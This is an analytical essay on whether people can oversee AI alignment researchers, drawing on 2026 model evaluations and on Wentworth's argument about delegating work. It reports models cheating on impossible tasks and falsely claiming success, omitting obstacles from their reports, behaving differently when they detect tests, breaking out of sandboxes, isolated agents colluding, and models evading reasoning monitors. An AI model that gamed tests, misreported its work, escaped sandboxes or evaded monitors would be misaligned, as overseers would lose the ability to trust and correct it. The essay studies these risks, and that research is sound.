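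His example of the child ruler depends on similar conditions. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle, an able administrator appointed to protect him, took the throne. Other adults who are just as clever as an adviser, and don't want him to be king, are usually what protects a young ruler from him. An overseer of superhuman AI researchers could find equally capable rivals only among other AI systems.

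## Do AI researchers fit the assumptions these methods make?

An overseer can borrow a manager's methods only if AI researchers resemble the people managers use them on. Asking for reports works if the staff are honest, routine checks work if the staff don't plan around them, and second opinions work if the reviewers don't make the same mistakes or cover for one another. By November 2026 there was some evidence on each of these conditions, mostly from developers' tests of their own models, but none of those models was a superhuman AI researcher. A more capable system might behave better, or it might misbehave in ways that are harder to detect.

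### False reports of finished work

Testers sometimes give a model coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and count how often it cheats or falsely claims success. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of such tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues cite as a sign that behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder. The rate fell to 12.5 per cent when the instructions told the model not to cheat. Similar instructions had reduced cheating less in earlier models. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that they lowered that model's rate from 37.5 to 20 per cent and Opus 4.6's from 45 to 37.5 per cent.

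An overseer should give the instruction, but it can only help when the model recognises that what it is about to do is cheating. A researcher who runs an experiment five times and reports the best run, for example, may think of that as tidying up.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran a similar test on GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex.

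How much such a habit matters depends on how many of the overseer's tasks are impossible. Suppose that an AI researcher completes every possible task, and falsely claims to have completed a share *f* of the impossible ones. If a share *u* of all tasks are impossible, then:

false share of completion claims = (u × f) / (1 − u + u × f)

If *f* is 29 per cent and 2 per cent of tasks are impossible, about one claim in 170 is false. If 30 per cent of tasks are impossible, about one in nine is false. Ordinary software work is probably closer to 2 per cent. Alignment research could be closer to 30 per cent, because nobody knows beforehand which of its questions have answers. The 29 per cent figure comes from a single test, and *f* could be quite different for research tasks.

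Newer models have a subtler version of the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of its November 2026 tests, which says that both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. The surgeon who admits only his small mistakes does the same. An overseer can rerun code that an agent claims to have finished, but she can't easily look for an obstacle she doesn't know about.

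OpenAI had shelved the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. Reassuringly, tests can stop a release, but only for faults they reveal.

### Cheating without a hidden goal

None of this shows that the models have goals of their own. A student who copies an exam answer usually wants to pass. Bowkis and colleagues don't count isolated cheating of this kind as scheming.

The testers also chose conditions that make cheating likely. On Apollo's other tests of covert action, GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive, and Apollo found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than earlier models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic described Opus 4.7, the model with the 45 per cent rate, as having low rates of deception overall. Some of its faults were also easy for an overseer to notice, such as its refusal to help with 33 per cent of simulated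 safety research tasks, down from 88 per cent for Opus 4.6.

Other results are less comforting. In tests of coding agents, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 was better at sabotage than earlier models when the test called for it, and that it beat the human baseline on every hard sabotage task that had one. So if such a model doesn't sabotage research, it is probably because it isn't inclined to, and inclinations are harder to measure than abilities.

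After reviewing all the evidence on its own models, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at low. In November thezvi, who is often critical of Anthropic, tentatively agreed with the same rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

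A model can pose a low risk of catastrophe and still be dishonest in ordinary ways fairly often. The risk of catastrophe bears on whether a company should use the model at all, but an overseer deciding whether to believe a progress report should care more about ordinary dishonesty.

### Do the models behave better because they notice the tests?

A strategic subordinate has to recognise a check before adapting to it, and recent models often do. Apollo found that 22.1 per cent of GPT-5.5's samples expressed at least moderate awareness of an alignment test, up from 17.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 11.7 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex.

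One of Apollo's tests shows the problem. It gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50 per cent, to see whether the model would sandbag (deliberately do badly). GPT-5.5 scored 99.6 per cent, but in 52 per cent of those samples it also showed signs of recognising an alignment test, and some named the type of test. Without the reason to do badly, none did. We can't tell from this result how the model would have behaved if it had thought the situation was real.

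Anthropic's figures allow a slightly better guess. It tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit what a program can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 39 per cent of the scenarios, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Anthropic also examined its models' internal workings during behavioural audits and counted the transcripts in which a sense of being tested seemed to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes those figures.

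| Model | Went out of bounds in the sandbox | Sense of being tested shaped a choice in audits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

If the models went out of bounds less often only because they had become better at spotting tests, the two columns should change together. But between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the out-of-bounds rate fell by more than four fifths while the test-spotting figure hardly changed. The size of the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 also counts against this explanation. For test-spotting alone to lower the rate from 39 per cent to 3.1 per cent, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognise about 92 per cent of the scenarios as tests and behave perfectly in all of them.

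So I would guess that much of the improvement is real.

The guess is weak because the two columns come from different tests. A task that requires leaving a broken sandbox may look much more like a test than an ordinary audit does, which would make 92 per cent less far-fetched. Cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often its model's choices reflect a suspicion of being tested but gives little or no estimate of how much that suspicion changes the behaviour, or in which direction. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the suspicion makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

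Researchers can measure the effect more directly by suppressing a model's internal sense of being tested and observing its behaviour. When Anthropic did this to Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in other recent models, according to Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*. The intervention may change behaviour for other reasons too, but this is the best evidence here that models behave better when they think somebody is checking. It matters more to an overseer than any count of suspicious remarks.

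Cheating can also spoil a measurement when the model does not suspect a test. In June 2026 METR described how cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol had distorted its attempt to measure the model's abilities. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the rest. An evaluator would score it at 80 per cent if she counted the cheating as success and 60 per cent if she counted it as failure, but the model might have completed some of those 20 tasks honestly if it had tried. An overseer who judges an AI researcher by its record has the same problem, and she may not know which tasks it cheated on.

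Cheating of this sort may be only a habit. Rewarding high scores in training tends to produce a model that pursues them, whether or not it has reasoned about who is checking or why. Such a model resembles the unstrategic mechanic, and an unfamiliar check may well catch it. The tests show that models detect checks and sometimes act differently because of them, but provide much less evidence that models do so to protect a goal of their own.

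OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. This finding is about what the model can do rather than what it tends to do, but it still weakens one advantage of overseeing an AI researcher. The overseer can read the model's written reasoning, whereas a hospital administrator can't read a surgeon's thoughts.

### Workers who are supposed to be separate

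In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and acted together. This happened in a cybersecurity evaluation, so it doesn't show that AI reviewers would cover up each other's bad research. Talking to colleagues is also a normal way to get a job done. But an overseer who asks five agents for separate opinions needs the agents to actually be isolated, and METR's report shows that a developer's intention to isolate them doesn't guarantee that they are.

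Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 coordinating more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system. If such agents are copies of one model, they will share its blind spots, so even perfect isolation wouldn't make them independent.

This hardly matters for some work. In another demonstration, 1,000 Fable agents took 30 hours to convert an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The checking program would reject a faulty step even if every agent had misunderstood it in the same way, but no program can check a safety assessment like that.

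One model can still give overseers useful criticism of another from the same company. Natural20 reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview review the draft of its alignment findings on Opus 4.7. The review pointed out that the company had assembled the assessment under time pressure and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models, and Anthropic broadly agreed. But people could recognise these weaknesses once somebody mentioned them, and the exercise can't show what both the model and the staff overlooked.

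### Why errors collect where reviewers miss them

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if developers solved all this, and their AI researchers never cheated, schemed or colluded, the research could still mislead people badly. The first of their several reasons is the way developers train the agents.

When people reward research that they approve of, they discourage only the errors they notice. Suppose an AI researcher's work contains 50 obvious flaws and 50 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the obvious flaws and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. Training on her verdicts would then remove 45 obvious flaws and 5 subtle ones.

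| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaws | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle flaws | 50 | 45 |
| Flaws the reviewer finds | 50 | 9 |
| Flaws the reviewer misses | 50 | 41 |

The research now has half as many flaws as before. The reviewer finds 82 per cent fewer, so she will probably conclude that the work is now excellent, but the number she misses has fallen by only 18 per cent. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that training only removes flaws. Training could also teach the agent to replace an obvious flaw with a subtle one.

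The remaining errors may also be unlike any the reviewer has seen. A human scientist who wants to test whether a model schemes is unlikely to give the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. An AI agent might, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that models can pick up much fainter clues than a file name, such as who wrote a text. A reviewer who has spent twenty years learning how graduate students go wrong may not think to look for this mistake, though it would be easy to fix once she knew about it.

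A thousand agents can also produce far more papers than anyone can read carefully, and a hurried reviewer misses more errors. If some agents invent the measures that others try to score well on, a flaw in one measure affects every study that uses it. Some of the eventual research may rest on concepts that no human can follow, in which case a reviewer can't find the errors however much time she has.

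People make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. The physicists were wrong for decades, but later experiments corrected them and nobody was harmed in the meantime. An error in a safety assessment could be discovered only after a dangerous model has been released.

That contrast is slightly overstated for the systems of 2026. Companies have released imperfect models, seen them misbehave and changed their minds, as Anthropic did when it gave up its "very low" rating. This ordinary error correction worked because the harm was limited. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. They worry about later systems, whose first serious failure may be too large to learn from.

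Direct evidence of undetected errors is scarce, because an error is recorded only when somebody detects it. The closest evidence comes from trials in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. In passages quoted by thezvi, Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that was only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. In two of the scenarios, 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Yet no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These failures don't look like attempts to deceive anyone. The participants valued the model's help highly, and it took separate graders to identify how poor the plans were.

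But the graders did say so, and the human reviewers of the two AI-run machine-learning projects rejected both papers. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI researchers make errors of judgement without meaning to mislead. It doesn't yet show that such errors get past competent experts on a large scale.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

Errors can also arise when someone combines results from several papers, even if each paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do.

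Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Before reading anything, the overseer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the next model is scheming. Each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, their evidence multiplies:

odds against scheming = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

That is a probability of about 0.1 per cent, and most people would release the model. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that the papers reveal nothing if it is. The probability becomes:

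0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5.1%

The risk is about fifty times what the overseer thought, although every paper reported its own result correctly. Ten more papers on the same theory would lower the risk in her first calculation to one in a million, but the second would still give 5 per cent. She would do better to spend the money on testing the theory.

The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the 10 per cent, which is the number she is least able to check. She also has to know that the papers share the theory. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, such as drawing a network that shows how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. That would help with assumptions that somebody has noticed. They also consider having an agent pick out a few key papers, so that there are fewer connections to trace, but the result would then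 depend on the agent's choice of papers.

Connections can also appear suddenly. Several studies might assume that a model can't interfere with its own training, because no existing model can. If the next model can, those studies will all fail together.

Developers already have to combine evidence in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind is "very unlikely" in its models, and supports this with four more cautious claims. Experience with earlier models and the results of the alignment assessment each make such misalignment unlikely. What Anthropic knows about its training methods, including experiments with deliberately harmful ones, makes it somewhat unlikely. Four partly independent reasons can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests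 more often than it believes. If they do, both the experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment could become less reassuring, and "very unlikely" would then rest mostly on the two weakest claims, which concern training methods.

This problem would remain even if the AI researchers were honest. An honest agent that had overlooked the shared theory would sincerely put the chance that the next model is scheming at 0.1 per cent. It would mention any doubts it had, which is very valuable, but it couldn't mention an assumption it hadn't noticed.

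Some ways of managing experts, such as asking them what went wrong and believing the answer, work only if the experts are honest. When the work is hard to supervise, honesty alone is not enough for any of them. An overseer who knew that her AI researchers were honest could trust them to report what they believed, but she would still need some reason to think they were right before accepting a safety assessment.

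## Must the people directing AI alignment research be alignment experts?

John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that an overseer probably can't tell whether AI researchers are right unless she understands alignment well herself. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, in green and transparent ink. The expert knows that nobody could draw this, but the client knows too little to follow his explanation. Wentworth expects people who ask an AI to solve alignment to be like the client. His argument goes roughly like this:

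1. People who delegate intellectual work get good results only if they can tell good work from bad, or a good expert from a bad one.
2. People who couldn't do the work themselves usually can't tell.
3. They don't notice when they have failed, so trying again doesn't help.

**Thus:** people who hope that AI will solve alignment should first get better at alignment themselves.

When the researcher is an AI, choosing the expert means choosing which answers to reward in training. Staff who can't tell expert reasoning from merely plausible reasoning will reward whatever sounds plausible. A more capable or more honest AI wouldn't give them the missing knowledge, so Wentworth thinks most proposals for automating alignment research neglect the main bottleneck.

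### How much a little understanding helps

Wentworth doesn't think the overseer has to be a complete expert. He expects each gain in understanding to help somewhat, and some invented numbers show how. Suppose that a share *p* of an AI's proposals are sound, and that the overseer accepts a share *a* of the sound ones and a share *x* of the unsound ones. Then:

share of accepted proposals that are sound = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × x)

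If 1 per cent of proposals are sound, and a director accepts 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, only about 8 per cent of what she accepts will be sound. Asking for more proposals would not raise that share. If she learned enough to accept only 5 per cent of the unsound ones, it would rise to 15 per cent, and if she accepted only 1 per cent of them, to 48 per cent.

Wentworth has in mind something narrower than what many people would call alignment expertise. He means knowing how to align systems much smarter than people, not the tricks that work on current ones. Nobody has such a system to practise on, so he expects everybody's understanding to remain partial. A company looking for this kind of expert couldn't rely only on a candidate's long record of testing models.

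An expert might also help without being the overseer. Wentworth mentions an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because its lever was identical to the one for the flaps. A small rubber wheel on the lever solved the problem. Better tools could similarly protect a non-expert from errors in alignment research, though Wentworth points out that the designer would have to know which errors to expect. One expert could design a tool for a hundred overseers, which would take much less expert time than reading everything the AI produced.

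### Tim Cook and the iPhone

The claim that people can't judge work they couldn't do applies to human managers too. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Jonathan Paulson objected that it would rule out delegation that works. Neither Tim Cook, who was then running Apple, nor any other single person could have designed an iPhone, yet iPhones work. Paulson thought such delegation succeeds because people can often be confident that work is right without being able to do it themselves. He accepted that a random layperson would struggle to check an AI's ideas about alignment, but expected AI researchers and engineers to be able to, as they do with papers from other laboratories.

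Wentworth replied that in most delegation, the client could have done the job, only needs to impress other non-experts, or is buying something standardised, such as a simple will. He added that a leader needn't be able to do the whole job, but should be able to do any given part of it that isn't a standard product. He doubted that Cook could do any of the non-standard parts of an iPhone but guessed that Steve Jobs basically could. He thought this was a major reason why Apple had made nothing as important since Cook took over.

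This is weak evidence, because Jobs and Cook differed in many ways and Jobs never trained as an engineer. Wentworth also guessed that Boeing's planes are "wildly suboptimal" because nobody like Jobs runs the company. If every success under a less expert leader counts as suboptimal, no example could disprove his claim. The physicists who directed projects in sciences they had never practised seem to be counterexamples to his standard. The leadership studies somewhat support the milder claim that leaders who know the work tend to get better results.

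Wentworth's explanation of why delegation sometimes works is more useful. Patients are easy to fool with placebos, he wrote, but other doctors have at least a vague idea of what should work. Apple may likewise depend more on engineers judging one another's work than on Cook's ability to judge it. An overseer of superhuman AI researchers would have no human colleagues who could judge the researchers' work.

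### Commissioning a moon landing

A commenter called DirectedEvolution suggested that a non-expert can commission a project if three conditions hold. Success must be easy to recognise, the client must be able to offer a believable reward that motivates able people, and some group of experts must be capable of doing the work. President Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the moon. He wouldn't have needed to understand rockets, because he could see whether the astronauts arrived. Louis XV had plenty of money and status to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but doctors in his time had no standard way of telling whether a treatment worked.

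DirectedEvolution agreed with Wentworth that alignment does not yet meet the condition about seeing success, but suggested that people could still delegate parts of the work that they already know how to judge, such as proposing solutions to a well-defined puzzle and looking for ways to defeat them. To illustrate, the commenter gave ChatGPT one such puzzle, and it produced solutions and objections, though none was new.

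Wentworth's uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to make an app for tracking his customers, and the app was slow and buggy. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that nobody needs to know how to program to see that. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle couldn't tell in advance which developers were competent and couldn't afford to keep paying for whole apps until he found one who was.

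AI could remove much of that difficulty, because fifty attempts at an app might soon cost less than one human developer. The client's ignorance should then matter less than it did for Wentworth's uncle, as long as the work's faults show in use. It would matter just as much for a safety assessment, whose faults may not show until it is too late. Wentworth has since described a laboratory that adopts a false solution to alignment, speeds up its AI's self-improvement, and only afterwards discovers that it hadn't solved the problem.

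### When checking is easier than producing

Paulson is optimistic because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, finding the two prime numbers whose product is 1,022,117 takes a while by hand, but anyone can multiply 1,009 by 1,013 and confirm the answer. Fischer even said that Wentworth's argument would prove P = NP, the widely doubted conjecture that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

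Wentworth replied that these mathematical problems come with an exact specification. In practice, delegation often fails because the client specified the wrong thing or the expert misunderstood her. Fischer then suggested that the real obstacle is that people can't specify or verify a solution to alignment, not that they can't produce one. Wentworth said this was fair. He was still fairly confident that the client's ignorance would cause trouble, but less confident that he had correctly explained how.

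If Fischer is right, the overseer needs to be good at recognising sound alignment research. Doing such research is probably good practice for that, but there could be other ways to practise.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, wrote in a later review that Wentworth had not engaged with the principle that validating an idea is easier than generating it. She argued that if the principle were mostly false, someone with a correct solution to alignment would find it no easier to convince people than someone with a wrong one. She thinks a cautious developer could get some value from delegating if it moved one step at a time and had strong protections against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. A reckless developer might ask its AI for advice and follow the AI's reckless plan.

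Kosoy's principle probably holds on the whole, but it is much more useful for some claims than for others. If an AI reports a mistake on page 12 of a paper, the overseer can check that page, but if it reports that the paper contains no mistakes, she has to look for every mistake it could have missed. A conclusion that the next model isn't scheming is also a claim that something is absent. In terms of the earlier invented example about spotting flaws, judging would be much easier than doing for the reported mistake but perhaps hardly easier for the safety assessment.

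### Would human researchers do any better?

Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, asked why any of this was a reason to prefer human research. If people are too incompetent to recognise good alignment work, he wrote, their own attempts to solve the problem are doomed too. Wentworth answered that people who want to hand alignment to AI usually haven't tried to understand it deeply. He also told DirectedEvolution that people who can't check a solution today may learn to.

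Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said that Wentworth's description didn't fit him. Karnofsky wants people to do alignment research now, partly so that they will be better able to automate it, and he expects alignment researchers to be central to that attempt. He thinks that if today's researchers would succeed given much more time, they are also reasonably likely to succeed with many AI researchers of roughly human ability. So Karnofsky and Wentworth give similar advice about who should be in charge but disagree about the chances of success.

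Byrnes's objection assumes that an AI could mislead people about as easily as a human colleague could. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that this may not be true, because people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, and might not have such evidence about an AI.

Suppose the proposals in the example came from human researchers, so that 8 per cent of the accepted ones were sound. An AI's proposals might be ten times as likely to be sound, but its unsound ones might be five times as likely to be accepted, because its developers had rewarded it for convincing people. The overseer would then accept half of the unsound proposals and, by the formula, about 17 per cent of all the proposals she accepted would be sound. She would still do better with the AI, unless it was deliberately hiding flaws. In that case, perhaps none of its proposals on the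 most important question would be sound, and her checking would be the only protection.

### Research that experiments can't settle

Carlsmith thinks some types of alignment research are harder to check than others. People can check some of it against a score, an experiment or a proof. He calls the rest conceptual, meaning that people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples are deciding which threats are realistic and planning an overall safety strategy. Relativity was a huge advance in ideas, but it wouldn't count as conceptual in his sense because physicists could test its predictions.

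Scientists have a good record of settling questions by experiment, and mathematicians by proof, but people who argue about philosophy or the distant future often go on disagreeing. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the checkable research first and using it to make the conceptual research safer. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on oversight methods, such as having AI critics help a human reviewer. They could also study how models behave as tasks get harder. If a model trained on problems of difficulty one also gave good answers at difficulty two, where people could still check them, that would be some evidence that its answers would be good at difficulty three, where people couldn't.

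One reader objected that a model might have learned to write whatever looks good to humans. Such a model would pass at difficulties one and two, where work that looks good usually is good, and fail at difficulty three. Carlsmith himself says that such tests don't work on schemers.

Carlsmith bases his argument on the track record of whole disciplines and on a hope about how AI behaviour will generalise, not on evidence about leaders. He also focuses mainly on AI systems about as good as the best human researchers. He thinks building one probably won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test, though he expects the longer path to safe superintelligence to involve more conceptual work.

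### Where the overseer's expertise matters most

An overseer's expertise probably matters least when a reliable score measures what she wants. This is consistent with Anthropic's experiment on alignment benchmarks, in which agents did about as well without a human expert's idea as with one.

But even experimental research can need conceptual judgement. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave the example of two published figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. One was about 1 millisecond and the other about 10. Repeating the experiments would produce the same two numbers. The commenter thinks one experiment measured something else, apparently how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells.

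Carlsmith replied that once an AI suggested this explanation, people could probably test it. The commenter was worried about explanations that an AI never suggests. If the AI reports that an analysis includes every important idea, the overseer has no experiment to run to check that claim. An expert is more likely than a generalist to notice that an honesty test measures something else, and noticing this may be the most valuable thing she can do while she is still better at it than the AI.

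In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing which directions matter. In March 2026, he thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement about this within 18 months. He also expected senior researchers with good taste to become much more valuable as the cost of running experiments fell.

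The overseer's judgement matters even more on purely conceptual questions, because she can't check it by experiment. Alignment experts also disagree most on these questions, so a company's board would have to decide which expert to trust. Wentworth's argument applies to the board as well. If its members can't tell good alignment reasoning from bad, they may appoint the most plausible candidate and never find out that they chose badly.

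### Grading the reasoning instead of the answer

An overseer might not need to know which conclusions are right if she can recognise good ways of reaching them. Clymer (2025) makes this argument in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, replying to Wentworth and the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this proposal, human graders would give AI agents research questions on which they had no strong opinions themselves, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. The graders would score the agents on how they responded to evidence and whether they identified important uncertainties. Several agents trained in slightly different ways would then research and debate the questions that mattered, such as whether to release a model.

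Clymer also wants developers to test the result, for example by withholding everything published after 2020 and seeing whether the agents rediscover the main findings in various fields. For these purposes, a careful economist might be as good a grader as an alignment researcher. However, the plan depends on the agents' good habits carrying over from work on student loans to work on alignment, and Clymer says it clearly fails if the agents are seriously misaligned.

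A commenter replied that Clymer had misread his critics, who predict that AI will produce "slop" in the sense of subtly bad work that is hard to distinguish from good work, rather than obviously poor work. Clymer answered that training would teach the agents to find such flaws to the extent that humans could identify them. That makes the human graders' ability important again.

A little evidence suggests that subtle errors get harder to find as models improve. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes a user's experience of asking models from 2024 for mathematical proofs. Claude 3.5's proofs were the first to fool the user for a while, and the holes in o1's took longer to find. But this is one person's impression of old models, and a better model should also make fewer errors.

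### Handing over before the gap gets large

Overseers could avoid some of these problems by never directing a researcher far more capable than themselves. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, recommends in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) that people defer to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Deferring here means letting the AI do virtually all the work of developing and aligning its successors, and make the strategic decisions too. The first systems to take over would be roughly as capable as the best human experts, though they might work more than 30 times as fast. They would then decide whether to build and trust something more capable.

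Redwood argues that weaker systems are less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and less able to seize power if something goes wrong. A smarter system would work faster, but Redwood thinks this would save little time, because people would need months to prepare for the handover anyway. If they need six months, and the AI then has two years of work to do at human speed, a system 20 times as fast as a person would finish in about five weeks, and one 500 times as fast in a day and a half. The faster system would save only about five weeks out of seven months.

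Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, has a similar goal. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he doesn't think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves, but he hopes they can manage the "much easier" task of building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

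Keeping the gap between overseers and AI researchers small would make the leadership studies more relevant. Until the handover, an expert overseer would be roughly the equal of her AI researchers, as Goodall recommends for leaders of human experts. But Redwood's argument is about how the risks from AI change with its capability, and it relies little on evidence about human managers.

The plan also requires that the AI isn't scheming, and Redwood mostly assumes that developers will ensure this separately. Even without scheming, Redwood thinks a person might need many months or even years to check a long project that involves philosophical reasoning. It therefore suggests training models under stronger and weaker human oversight and measuring how much worse they behave under the weaker oversight. If weak oversight made little difference on tasks that people could check by other means, there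 would be some reason to trust a model on tasks where even the best human oversight is weak.

In another of Redwood's tests, the AI would try to reproduce conceptual research that organisations had done but never published. The test would need alignment experts, because someone who understood the unpublished work would have to judge whether the AI's version was as good.

The gap might not stay small for long. Handing the research over to AI safely might require an AI that learns from limited experience as efficiently as top human experts. Such an AI might quickly become far superhuman, because it could learn from much more data than anyone meets in a lifetime. Redwood guesses that the handover wouldn't require this ability, but isn't confident, and has no particular solution if it does. Commenting on Wentworth's post, aysja doubted that any AI would be smart enough to solve new scientific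 problems but not smart enough to deceive people.

Redwood also finds disagreement among alignment experts less worrying than one might expect. It names four researchers who disagree enormously and thinks AI that reasons about as well as any of them would probably be good enough, though mistakes could make the work several times slower. This is partly because AI systems could do enough research to pursue many strategies in parallel and settle some of the disagreements by experiment. A human overseer deciding whether to hand over control can't hedge in this way, because she has to either approve the handover or delay it, and she may not be able to reverse a mistaken approval.
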